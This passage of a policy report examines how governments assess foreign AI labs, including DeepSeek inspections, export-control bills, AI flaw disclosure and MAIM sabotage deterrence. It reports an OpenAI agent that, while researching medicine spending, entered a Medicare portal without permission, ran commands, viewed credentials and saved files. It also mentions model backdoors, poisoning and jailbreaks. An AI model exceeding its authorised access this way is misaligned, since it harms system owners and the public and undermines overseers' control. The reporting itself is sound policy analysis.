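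### Intelligence assessments before exports

Section 709 of S. 4615 would require the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to send an assessment to the president and the intelligence committees at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a licence to export AI technology. The rule would cover the most advanced AI chips, the equipment for making chips, and the weights of American models. The DNI would work through the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies. The DNI would also have to write an assessment before the United States joined any agreement on AI with a foreign government.

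Most of the required contents concern the country that would receive the technology. Analysts would examine its export controls, its dealings with China and Russia, and any past transfers to them. They would also have to say whether the export would strengthen American dominance in AI, and supporters of a sale could cite a finding that it would.

One item requires the analysts to judge how much the American lead would suffer if the recipient passed the technology on, which depends on knowledge of Chinese labs. Suppose a Malaysian data centre wants 20,000 chips and might rent them to a Chinese developer. The sale would do little harm if the developer already has plenty of chips, but it could save the developer months if a shortage of chips is the only thing delaying its next model. Harrigan's proposed database of suppliers and expected capabilities would help with this judgement, although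 he designed it for military programmes.

The DNI could not block an export licence, and the Commerce Department could approve a sale despite a damning assessment. But Congress would know what the department had been told, and the assessment would be unclassified except for an optional annex, so ignoring it could embarrass the commerce secretary.

The 90-day wait is a bigger problem. The bill makes no exception for small orders or close allies, so a British university that needed a licence for a few chips would have to wait as long as a company in a country known for smuggling. The National Intelligence Council might copy text from one assessment to the next. Congress could avoid this by letting one assessment cover each country for a year, with a separate one for unusually large sales.

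### Chip bills that do not wait for an assessment

Congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip measures to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. These are stricter than section 709 and depend less on intelligence. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chip sales, the Chip Security Act would combat smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, approved them in early December with few changes to the text. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had commented on the measures but had not endorsed them. The measures remain proposals until the defence bill becomes law.

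The export limits in an early version of the AI OVERWATCH Act depend little on what Chinese labs are doing. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes two thresholds of chip performance. Sellers would need a licence for chips above the lower threshold and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Congress could also block a licence by passing a joint resolution. Officials can measure a chip's performance without knowing anything about the buyer, so they would need to assess buyers only for chips between the two thresholds.

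The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. The same day, it voted 47 to 0 for a separate bill ordering a report on China's AI capabilities. The committee could have asked for the report first and used it to set the thresholds. Its members presumably thought the case for restrictions was already strong enough, and a long study would have given Chinese companies more time to buy chips. But fixed thresholds go out of date as chips improve, and a regular report on Chinese labs would help Congress decide when to change them.

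The updated act is stricter. Lau and colleagues say it would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them, so no assessment of a Chinese lab could justify a licence for those chips.

### A counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department decides on export licences and houses CAISI, so foreign spies have good reason to target it. Section 606 would have the DNI seek an agreement with the commerce secretary to open a counterintelligence office at the department's headquarters. The DNI would appoint the office's director to a three-year term, and the secretary would appoint the deputy. The office would warn staff about spies and pass on intelligence relevant to their work. It would also find ways for the department's experts, including those without security clearances, to share what they know with the intelligence agencies.

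The dispute over Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large customer of Nvidia, shows why Congress might want this. Lau and colleagues cite New York Times reports that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. The newspaper also reported that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations unfounded. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026.

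An office like this might have brought the intelligence and the smuggling investigation together sooner, but it could not have forced Commerce officials to act on either. The bill would also only require the DNI to "seek to establish" the office by January 1, 2028, and the commerce secretary could refuse to sign the agreement.

### Whether to disclose a flaw in an AI system

An agency that finds a weakness in a foreign model must decide whom to tell. The American government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for ordinary software flaws. Under a 2017 policy, several agencies review a flaw together and decide whether to tell the software's maker, so it can fix the flaw, or keep it secret for spying.

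Section 710 would give the NSA's director 90 days to decide whether this process works for AI. If he found that it did not, and that AI flaws were important enough to need a review, he would have another 30 days to set one up. The bill defines flaws to include weaknesses that let an outsider poison a model, steal it, copy its abilities or get around its safety training. The director would also have to say whether reporting AI flaws would send companies more notices than they could handle. This worry is reasonable because testers can find new jailbreaks for most models, and a developer cannot urgently fix thousands of them.

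The choice is harder for AI because rival models often share weaknesses. Suppose the NSA discovers a prompt that makes both an American model and a Chinese one reveal their users' documents. If the agency tells the American developer, millions of customers will be safer. But the Chinese developer may learn of the fix and make the same change, and the NSA would lose a source of intelligence. The NSA therefore has a reason to keep such weaknesses secret, and section 710 would put its director in charge of the evaluation. He would have to consult the CIA and the FBI, which also collect intelligence, but he would not have to consult CAISI. Requiring him to consult CAISI too would give the users of AI models a better advocate.

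It is also unclear whether section 710 covers a deliberate backdoor. The bill defines a flaw as something a "third party" could exploit without authorisation, and a developer that plants a backdoor in its own model may not count as a third party. A criminal who discovered the trigger would count as one, so the NSA could reasonably include backdoors. Congress should state that they are covered, because businesses and allied governments would want to hear about a backdoor in a popular Chinese model more than any other finding.

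### The dispute over distillation

American developers' complaints about distillation raise a different problem, because the government has to rely on evidence that the accuser holds. Anthropic claims that operators linked to Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 million a day. That is far more than a few researchers would need, but the total does not show what the operators did with the answers or how Anthropic linked the accounts to Alibaba. Some of the traffic might have come from a reseller serving ordinary customers who cannot buy Claude directly.

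Anthropic could let an independent body, such as CAISI or the NSA, examine the account records in confidence and check whether the questions looked like an attempt to collect training data. One sign would be thousands of accounts asking for worked solutions in the same format. Proving that Alibaba had trained a model on the answers would be harder without Alibaba's own records. Similar wording in the two companies' models would be weak evidence, since the web now contains a lot of text written by Claude.

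Export controls are badly suited to preventing distillation, because section 709 covers the weights of American models and a company that distils a model never receives its weights. The pilot in section 701 would let the NSA warn American developers about attempts to copy their models, which could help them close the accounts involved sooner.

The same bill would also make trade-secret theft easier to prosecute. Economic espionage law now covers theft that benefits a foreign government or a body it substantially owns or controls. Section 810 would add any organisation based in a covered nation, so prosecutors would no longer need to show that Beijing controlled a private company such as Alibaba. Section 811 would create a new offence of knowingly sending a trade secret abroad without permission. Prosecutors would still have to show that the operators took a trade secret. Anthropic sells Claude's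 answers to the public, so a defendant could argue that the answers are not secret, even if the company's weights and training methods are. The dispute might then depend on whether a million answers together reveal something that no single answer does.

A distillation complaint could also lead to a ban under section 612. If the Commerce Department put a Chinese developer on the Entity List for copying American models such as Claude, the intelligence agencies would have to remove its products, although copying those models does not make a product dangerous to use. The listing should therefore rest on records that someone other than the accuser has checked.

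### What the bans and controls have achieved

Outsiders know little about how well agencies have complied with the DeepSeek bans. Congress did not require the DNI to report how many copies agencies removed under section 6604, or how often they used the exceptions. Even agencies that reported full compliance could have missed a DeepSeek model inside another company's product, because it may not carry DeepSeek's name. An annual count of removals, waivers and models found under other names would show Congress whether the bans were working, and it could be published without revealing what any agency was studying.

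The bans also do not cover private use, and were never meant to. Researchers have tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service, so an American business could use the model without dealing with a Chinese company. A backdoor in a Chinese model could therefore still harm the American economy, including Pentagon suppliers that use the model for their other work.

There is more evidence on chip exports, where different parts of the US government have treated the same companies differently. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records show that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent accounted for 150,000 of these and Alibaba for 75,000, together about a quarter of the total. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The approvals may have come before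 the listings, so this does not prove that officials ignored a warning. But section 709 would have required the intelligence agencies to give their view before Commerce approved the sales.

None of the approved chips had been shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending its H200 chips to China. The number of licences is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese labs gained. These labs could also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, a loophole that the Commerce Department did not address until it issued an interim rule in November 2026. An analyst who counted only the chips inside China would have underestimated what the labs could train.

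## Security bodies outside the United States

Congress banned DeepSeek from American defence systems without requiring anyone to test its models. Security bodies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Czech Republic have published findings to support their warnings about Chinese AI, but most concern mobile apps, data storage and Chinese law rather than the models. In 2026, an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company was free to decide whether to report it.

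### Taiwan's inspection of five Chinese apps

The National Security Bureau (NSB) is Taiwan's top intelligence agency. Under the Republic of China's *Organic Law of the National Security Bureau* (1993), as first published, it guides and coordinates the other security and intelligence agencies. On November 16, 2025, the bureau released the results of an inspection of five apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the bureau acted under the National Intelligence Services Act, with help from the Justice Ministry's investigators and the criminal police.

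The inspectors first checked each app against 15 security indicators from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' standard for mobile apps. The indicators cover the collection of personal data, excessive permissions, data sharing, the extraction of system information, and access to biometric data such as fingerprints. DeepSeek, which Taiwan had barred from government devices that February, failed the fewest indicators, with 8. Yiyan failed 9, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, and Tongyi 11.

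These totals are a crude measure because they give every failure the same weight, so an app loses as much for asking for a user's location as for copying fingerprints. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) lists the faults all five apps shared: they asked for location data, collected screenshots, made users accept unreasonable privacy terms and gathered details of the user's device. Many popular apps from other countries also ask for location data. The bureau would have made a stronger case by testing a few American and Taiwanese chatbots against the same standard.

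For the second part, the inspectors judged the apps' answers against 10 indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center. The apps called Taiwan "a province of China" and avoided words such as "democracy" and "human rights". They also readily produced inflammatory or defamatory text. The bureau concluded that the Chinese government censors and controls the models' "data systems". The answers are good evidence that the developers follow Chinese rules on political content. They are weaker evidence of state control over data, since a company can train a model to avoid certain words without giving officials access to its servers. For state control over data, the bureau relied mainly on Chinese laws that require companies to hand over user data.

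The bureau's most alarming and least clear finding is that the models could, in certain circumstances, launch remote code execution, which normally means making someone else's computer run a program. The bureau may have meant that the models write attack code on request, as many models do. If it meant that an attacker could take over the app, everyone who had installed it would need to remove it at once. None of the reported findings concerns a backdoor.

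### What Taiwanese agencies may use

The bureau advised the public not to download the apps. It is less clear which of them officials were already barred from using. Focus Taiwan reported that the public sector had banned only DeepSeek. Four days after the bureau's announcement, Deputy Minister of Digital Affairs Isabel Hou told legislators that no government agency could use AI applications developed in China, according to Taipei Times.

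A general cabinet rule probably explains the conflict. A press report reposted by Taiwan's forestry agency says the rule bars government agencies from using information products made by Chinese brands, which would cover Doubao without naming it. According to the same report, the ban on AI services extends to models that an agency downloads and runs locally, so it addresses the risk of a backdoor in the weights as well as the risk of sending data to China.

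The Ministry of Digital Affairs had classed DeepSeek as a risk to national cybersecurity under principles that the cabinet announced in 2019. Such restrictions have had a firmer legal basis since December 1, 2025, when amendments to the ministry's *Cyber Security Management Act* (2025) took effect. Article 3 lets the ministry designate any system, service or product that poses a direct or indirect risk to national cybersecurity and so affects government operations or social stability. Article 11 bars government agencies from downloading, installing or using designated products. Where necessary, the ban also covers public internet access on an agency's premises, such as the Wi-Fi in a city hall. The Act's definition of a government agency excludes the military and the intelligence services.

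An official who needs a banned product must show that no alternative exists. The chief information security officers of the agency and of the body that supervises it must both agree, and the ministry then decides. A government laboratory that wanted to test DeepSeek for backdoors could easily meet the first condition, because no other product would do. But it could face the same delays as an American laboratory that needs a waiver.

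Under this law, intelligence officers can investigate a product, but a civilian ministry decides whether to restrict it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (December 2025)* (2025) records that the ministry issued rules on December 19 for reviewing harmful products and published forms for reporting intelligence about them. The ministry can restrict a product without new legislation, and could presumably lift the restriction in the same way. In the United States, by contrast, Congress named DeepSeek in the statute.

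The ministry also tests apps itself. In May 2026 it published results for four Chinese apps, including the map service Amap, in *高德地圖等4款中製App資安檢測* (2026). None was an AI model, but the 15 checks would work equally well on a chatbot app. For example, the testers checked whether an app sends data while closed and whether it sends data to servers in China.

Taiwan has also tried to reduce its need for Chinese models. According to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024), the National Science and Technology Council began work in April 2023 on TAIDE, a model that uses Taiwan's vocabulary and cultural context. Its developers took Meta's Llama models and trained them further on carefully filtered text in traditional Chinese. TAIDE therefore still depends on a foreign lab, and filtering the new text would not remove a flaw already in Llama's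 weights.

### South Korea's warning and download block

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) reached similar conclusions about DeepSeek nine months before Taiwan's inspection. The NIS oversees cybersecurity operations, according to *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks* (Kim, 2025). It announced the results of a technical check on February 9, 2025. According to the Asia Business Daily's *NIS*, the check found that DeepSeek collected too much personal information, used everything users typed as training data, shared user information with advertisers without restriction, and stored data on servers abroad.

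The NIS was particularly concerned that DeepSeek collected keystroke patterns, the rhythm and timing of a person's typing, which can identify the person even without a name. It said other generative AI services did not collect them. It found a function that communicated with Chinese companies' servers and could transfer chat records to them. The NIS also questioned DeepSeek's answers on matters of national pride, according to The Edge Malaysia's *South Korean spy agency says DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data* (2025).

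These findings describe DeepSeek's online service and would not apply to a copy of the weights on an isolated computer. The keystroke finding may also have soon become outdated. The Czech cyber agency later noted that DeepSeek's December 2024 privacy policy mentioned collecting keystroke data, but the February 2025 version did not. DeepSeek may have stopped collecting the data or only stopped disclosing that it does.

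The week before its announcement, the NIS had written to urge government agencies to take precautions. Several ministries restricted DeepSeek, including those responsible for defence, foreign affairs and trade. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea ministries restrict DeepSeek's AI service usage* reports that the Environment Ministry blocked DeepSeek as a harmful website because the ministry handles sensitive information about national infrastructure. An official letter also warned staff not to enter personal data or confidential business material into any generative AI system, which was sensible because employees can leak secrets to American chatbots as well.

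South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, ordered a temporary block on downloads of the DeepSeek app until the company changed how it handled data, according to the OECD's *South Korea blocks AI chatbot DeepSeek over data privacy concerns* (2025). The block affected ordinary users, and DeepSeek could end it by complying with privacy law. Compliance would not settle a security agency's worry that Beijing might order the company to hand over data in secret.

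### The Czech warning and its duties

The Czech National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) gave the most detailed public reasons in its eight-page *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025). It issued the warning under section 12(1) of the country's 2014 cybersecurity law, under which NÚKIB issues a warning when it learns of a threat. The warning covers DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interface (which lets other companies' software use its models). It applies to devices with access to important government systems, critical infrastructure and other essential services.

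NÚKIB rated the threat "High", meaning likely to very likely. Organisations covered by the cybersecurity law must use this rating in their risk analysis and respond with adequate measures, but the warning does not oblige them to ban DeepSeek. A hospital covered by the law might block the app on every phone that can open patient records and allow it on a separate computer in the press office. The law also requires many of these organisations to consider such risks when they choose suppliers, and doing so does not count as an unlawful restriction of competition. The hospital could therefore refuse a booking system that sends patients' questions to DeepSeek.

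NÚKIB combined three kinds of evidence. Its technical findings are the easiest to check, because other researchers can examine the same apps:

- The iPhone app switched off a protection against sending data unencrypted, used an outdated encryption method, and contained its encryption keys in its own code.
- The Android app did not properly check that it was talking to a genuine server, so an attacker on public Wi-Fi could intercept passwords and messages.
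- Another weakness in the Android app let an attacker modify it without breaking its digital signature, the mark that normally shows that nobody has tampered with a program.

DeepSeek could fix all of these faults with an update, but it could not change the second kind of evidence, which concerns Chinese law. NÚKIB cites the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires every Chinese citizen and organisation to support the state's intelligence work and keep it confidential. The warning lists nothing DeepSeek could do to have it withdrawn, and the legal argument would apply equally to any other Chinese developer.

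The third kind of evidence, on DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state, is uneven. NÚKIB points out that founder Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium hosted by China's prime minister, and that the company has offices in a government-subsidised technology district. A successful Chinese company would probably have such connections whether or not it helped spies. NÚKIB gives much stronger evidence of Chinese espionage against the Czech Republic. It attributes attacks on a Foreign Ministry network since 2022 to APT31, a hacking group associated with China's Ministry of State Security. But APT31 did not need DeepSeek for those attacks, so they are better evidence of Beijing's intentions than of the company's role.

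NÚKIB also relied on classified information and findings from foreign partners. One unnamed partner said the app sent data to servers in Russia managed by a Chinese company. Outsiders cannot judge that claim without knowing which version the partner tested.

The agency also cited the ten countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek by April 2025, including Taiwan, South Korea and Australia. It saw their variety as a sign that the concerns were objective. In November, Taiwan's NSB likewise cited foreign warnings and bans. This reasoning is risky because governments that share intelligence may all be relying on the same few tests. A foreign ban adds evidence only if that government did its own analysis.

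NÚKIB exempted security research, as well as DeepSeek's open-source models when an organisation runs them locally with no connection to the company's servers. A Czech ministry can therefore install a DeepSeek model that a Taiwanese ministry is not allowed to install. The exemption fits the agency's evidence, which is mostly about data leaving the country. It also requires that a model's "entire source code" be public and open to analysis. This condition suits ordinary software better than AI, because a backdoor would be in the model's weights rather than its code.

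The Czech government went further than NÚKIB on July 9, 2025, the day the agency signed the warning. NÚKIB reports that the cabinet told ministries and other central bodies to stop using DeepSeek's products on state-owned devices, with the same exemption for local models. They had 30 days to comply.

Later warnings may reach many more organisations because a new Act replaced the 2014 law in November 2025. The old law covered about 600, according to Forvis Mazars' *The new Cybersecurity Act*, and Kinstellar's *The Czech Cybersecurity Authority calls upon entities to notify their regulated services* (2026) puts the expected number under the new one above 6,000. In September 2025 NÚKIB also issued a second *Warning* (2025) that went beyond single companies to cover transfers of system and user data to China in general. This is harder to evade than a ban on a named developer because it applies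 to the data whatever name is on the product.

### European law and British agreements

NÚKIB's warning places duties on Czech organisations but not on DeepSeek. The European Union's AI Act, which also applies in the Czech Republic, places duties on developers, including foreign ones that offer models in the EU. The AI Office, a civilian part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

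That last duty gives European officials a legal reason to ask how well a foreign lab guards its weights, which outside analysts struggle to determine. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

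These powers are greater than any that the Asian or Czech bodies used against DeepSeek, but they have limits. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model from the European market, but it cannot erase the copies that people have already downloaded. A company with no staff, property or customers in Europe might also ignore a fine. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so each country's security services must decide which models are safe for their work.

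The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but Parliament has not given it the power to make developers submit their models for testing. In 2026 it tested two of the most advanced American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by agreement with the companies. The institute can test published open-weight models without an agreement, and it has used such models to estimate how far Chinese labs lag on cyber tasks.

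Officials can learn more through voluntary access than by demanding documents, because a willing developer can explain its model and switch off the safeguards for a test. But the developer chooses what to offer and can refuse next time, so the institute has a reason to avoid offending companies, particularly when it decides how much to publish. A statutory right to test the most capable models sold in Britain would reduce that pressure, although officials would still need the developers' help to test them well.

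### Australia and the OpenAI agent

In 2026, Australia learned that a government may know little about a foreign lab that has entered its systems. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that on June 18, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending on medicines for skin disease in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it entered the portal without permission, ran commands, looked at internal files and login credentials, and saved files there.

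OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model saw patients' records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learnt of the break-in in August while reviewing its training incidents, and emailed the government at a publicly listed address on September 10. That was 84 days after the break-in. The company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public.

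Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended the intrusion, but a security agency that noticed it in June would have needed the company's records to rule out espionage. Australia's measures against DeepSeek did not help, because the AI agent came from a company in an allied country.

Australian agencies could investigate the break-in, and the government considered whether it had broken existing law, but no rule required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that reporting was voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

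The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the prime minister's department ran it with several bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, so the public cannot see how the agent got in or whether the agencies missed any signs of it.

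A reporting deadline alone would have made only a modest difference. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by early September at the latest, which was still at least six weeks after the break-in. OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely to discover it sooner. The government's proposals would address this by requiring companies to maintain security controls throughout a model's development, not only after its release. UA.News, relaying The Guardian, lists further duties under consideration, such as allowing independent evaluation and publishing a safety framework. A new AI safety regulator would enforce them with what Albanese called "significant penalties". *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the regulator as a plan, and the government intends to introduce the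 legislation in 2027.

The review also recommended that officials consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a developer criminally liable if its model did harm and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This would suit the Medicare case better than an offence that depends on intent, since apparently nobody at OpenAI told the model to break in. Its effect would depend on what counts as reasonable. Companies would struggle to know what a vague standard required of them, but a standard that only listed common industry practices could excuse carelessness if it were widespread.

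Parliament's joint committee on AI suggested another way to gain influence over foreign labs. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the committee recommended letting companies train models in Australia only if they give security agencies access to new models before release. But a company could avoid this condition by training elsewhere, and an agent running on an overseas server can reach an Australian website just as easily.

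The committee's final report partly addresses that gap. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the report proposes evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the labs, and suggests that companies training abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on institutes such as Britain's to share their findings. The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must report to certain authorities, though a regulator could still investigate independently. This would encourage candid reports but make some negligence harder to punish. None of the committee's 46 recommendations changes the law by itself.

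### China's controls on foreign services

China regulates foreign AI mainly by controlling which services the public may use. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the leading regulator under the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies block it or take other technical measures against it. The interim measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company that used an American model only for its own research could fall outside them.

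The CAC can also examine foreign technology through a separate cybersecurity review. In May 2023 it announced that products from the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed such a review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It said the products had serious security problems but did not publish the technical evidence. Officials could use a similar procedure if infrastructure operators wanted to buy an American AI product. They currently have little occasion to do so, since ordinary customers in China cannot buy services such as Claude directly.

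China also collects information about weaknesses in its own companies' products. NÚKIB describes a 2021 rule that requires manufacturers to report a security flaw to the industry ministry within two days of discovering it. The ministry passes these reports to the Ministry of State Security, and manufacturers may not disclose the flaws to foreign organisations. If the rule covers AI products, Chinese intelligence could learn of a dangerous flaw in a DeepSeek service before the company's foreign customers did.

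| Body | Legal basis | Access to the model | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: NSB | National Intelligence Services Act | Public apps | Scores and sample answers | Advice to the public; separate rules bar Chinese AI from government agencies |
| South Korea: NIS | Its role in overseeing cybersecurity | DeepSeek's public service | Summary of findings | Notice to agencies; several ministries restricted use |
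| Czech Republic: NÚKIB | 2014 cybersecurity law, section 12(1) | Public apps, plus partners' findings | Eight pages of reasons, some from classified sources | Regulated organisations must treat the threat as high; the cabinet banned use on state devices |
| European Union: AI Office | AI Act | The Commission can demand information and request access for evaluation | Limited by duties to protect trade secrets | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |
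| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Whatever developers offer, and published weights | Selected results | None that binds a developer |
| Australia: rapid review by several agencies | Government commission; no duty on developers to report | No right of access to unreleased models | Recommendations without findings | Plans for a regulator, mandatory reporting and penalties |
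| China: CAC | 2023 generative AI measures; cybersecurity review rules | Security assessment of certain public services | In the Micron case, a conclusion without technical evidence | Blocked services or limits on purchases |

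## Effects on competition between states

A government's assessments of foreign AI labs influence both its own behaviour and that of its rivals. American leaders who learn that they have a comfortable lead might give their developers more time for safety tests. Chinese leaders who learn that American analysts are listing their data centres might prepare for an attack. If each country can see enough of the other's work, they may be able to agree on limits that neither could secretly ignore.

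### What leaders can do with a measured gap

Leaders who don't know how advanced a rival's AI is have to guess, and a cautious defence planner will guess that the rival is close. An assessment can correct an overestimate. Suppose an American lab wants two more months to test a model before releasing it. If the president knows that Chinese labs are six months behind, he can accept the delay and still expect the American lab to be ahead. If he wrongly believes that they are one month behind, he may press the lab to skip the tests.

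Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with Beijing. Matthew Wein, a former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security, told the national security news site The Cipher Brief that a national strategy would help companies understand how the government assesses China's capabilities.

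Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that public comparisons leave out models that China has not released. A president who relied on them could still face the surprise that the assessment was supposed to prevent.

The gap between models may also be a poor measure of the military balance. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so a lead of a few months might have no effect on the battlefield. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argues in the same article that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to command systems. An assessment of the military balance would therefore have to cover the People's Liberation Army's use of AI as well as the labs.

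Leaders would also have to decide in advance how large a lead is enough, and Qian found nobody in Washington with a clear answer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come close to ruling out any such threshold. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he considers the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On that view, officials could cite any measured gap as a reason to widen it.

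### Whether watching a rival feeds a race

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that slowing down an adversary is one of the central goals of a race. Officials who study Chinese labs to recommend export controls are therefore already taking part in a race, even if they assess the labs carefully.

US agencies that assess foreign AI labs have reasons to exaggerate those labs' progress. If analysts miss a Chinese breakthrough, Congress will hold hearings about the failure. If they predict a breakthrough that never comes, few people will notice, especially when the prediction is classified. A frightening assessment also strengthens an agency's case for next year's budget. Chinese analysts who watch American labs have the same incentives, so each country could cite the other's alarm as proof that its own was justified.

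Even an accurate estimate can encourage haste, because the country that is behind also draws conclusions from it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

It is hard to show that assessments have caused anyone to hurry. The Cipher Brief reports that Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon on January 9, 2026, which stated that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. More than two months later, the intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment, which called China the most capable competitor in AI. Earlier or classified assessments may have influenced Hegseth, but commercial rivalry and politics were also pushing him to move quickly.

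Officials do not always exaggerate a rival's strength. Lutnick used CAISI's first results on DeepSeek to celebrate an American lead. The direction of an agency's bias depends on what its superiors want to hear, so Congress could reduce the bias by having outsiders compare the agency's old forecasts with what happened.

The choice of questions matters as much. Moolenaar's proposed study would have covered Chinese attitudes to AI risk, but Harrigan's cell would concentrate on military uses and weaknesses. Such a cell would have little reason to report that DeepSeek had adopted a policy of withholding some of its strongest models, even though that news might let American leaders relax. Congress should ask any such body to look for signs of caution as well as danger.

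### The proposal to deter rivals by sabotage

The best-known strategy for avoiding a race, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on threats of sabotage. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, described this form of deterrence in 2025. Its name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dared to attack.

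*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a state tried to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, its rivals would have strong reasons to disable the project. If the state lost control of the system, other countries' survival would be at risk, and if it kept control, it could use the system to dominate them. A state that expected its rivals to disable the project would not start it. The paper presents this partly as a prediction, on the view that a superpower would not accept a large disadvantage in AI. It also argues that an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, would typically lead to extreme escalation.

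If the threat of sabotage worked, both countries would slow down, which is mainly why it appeals to opponents of racing. Unlike nuclear deterrence, where a country can retaliate after an attack with its surviving missiles, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a country to act before its rival finishes, because it might be too weak to do so afterwards. The country therefore needs to know much more about its rival's work, and early enough to act.

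The threat involves three steps:

1. **Observe.** Analysts find the project and judge whether it is approaching a dangerous ability. They need to know which lab is running it, in which data centres, with which chips and training methods.
2. **Warn.** Leaders tell the rival what they will not tolerate. A precise warning is more convincing, but it may expose the spy or the stolen password behind it.
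3. **Disrupt.** If the rival continues, the state attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder that includes cyberattacks and poisoned models and ends, in extreme cases, with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

Poor intelligence would push a state towards the most violent options. Hackers must understand the lab's software and get past its defences to spoil a training run quietly, whereas a missile crew can destroy the data centre knowing little more than its location. The attacker would also have to keep watching afterwards, since the lab might restore the model from a saved copy within days.

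### Objections to the proposal

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that such a regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to sabotage it. Seeing enough is difficult because a data centre can look the same from a satellite whether it is training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions.

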